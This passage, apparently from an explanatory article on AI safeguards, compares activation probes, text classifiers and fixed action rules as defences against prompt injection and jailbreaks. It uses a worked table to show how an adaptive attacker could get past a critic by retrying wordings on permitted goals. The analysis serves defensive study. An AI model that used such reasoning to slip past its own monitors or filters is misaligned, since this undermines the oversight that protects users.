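Some evidence also suggests that the probe and a separate classifier miss the same attacks less often than two separate classifiers do. Cunningham and colleagues ran several classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less computation.

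All of them learned from similar examples, so the probe's advantage probably comes from using the chatbot's internal activations instead of the text that the classifiers use. TaskTracker gave Microsoft's stack a similar mix of text-based and activation-based checks.

This test used a fixed set of attacks, so no attacker was adapting to the combined checks. The correlation could rise if attackers searched for exchanges that got past both. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its final output. If so, attackers would need longer to find such exchanges, but they could still reuse any they found.

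### Rules on what an action can do

All the defences in both tests depended on how a model responded to text. In the email contest, a fixed rule could have limited the damage however the hostile email was worded, for example by letting the assistant write only to addresses the user had approved. Progent's low attack success rate on AgentDojo comes partly from rules like this.

To see how the two kinds of check fail, suppose that a critic misses 10 per cent of attempts whatever the attacker wants, and that a rule blocks 90 of the attacker's 100 possible goals. On a test set with one attempt at each goal, both would let through about 10 per cent. The similarity disappears when the attacker can choose the goal and try again:

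| Attacker's approach | Success against the critic alone | Success against the rule alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fifty tries at a goal the rule blocks | 99.5% | 0% |
| One try at a goal the rule permits | 10% | 100% |

The table assumes that the assistant always obeys the planted instruction and that the enforcement point covers every way to carry it out. Under these assumptions, the rule fails only on actions that its author permitted. An attack that uses a permitted action works every time until somebody changes the rule to block it, and then fails however it is worded. Retraining a critic or adding to a blocklist usually gives less certainty, because a new wording may still get through.

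Using both checks helps because the rule limits what an attacker can gain, much as the shop's refund limit does. But the miss rates don't multiply to 1 per cent. An attacker who knows the rule will choose one of the 10 permitted goals and then try different wordings on the critic. For those goals, only the critic can stop the attack, and there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one of 50 tries will succeed.

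There is less room for such a rule in a chatbot that must not explain how to make a weapon, because the harm is in its answer. Anthropic could refuse every chemistry question, a rule that a program could enforce more easily, but students would lose the legitimate help that the permitted half of the constitution is meant to protect.
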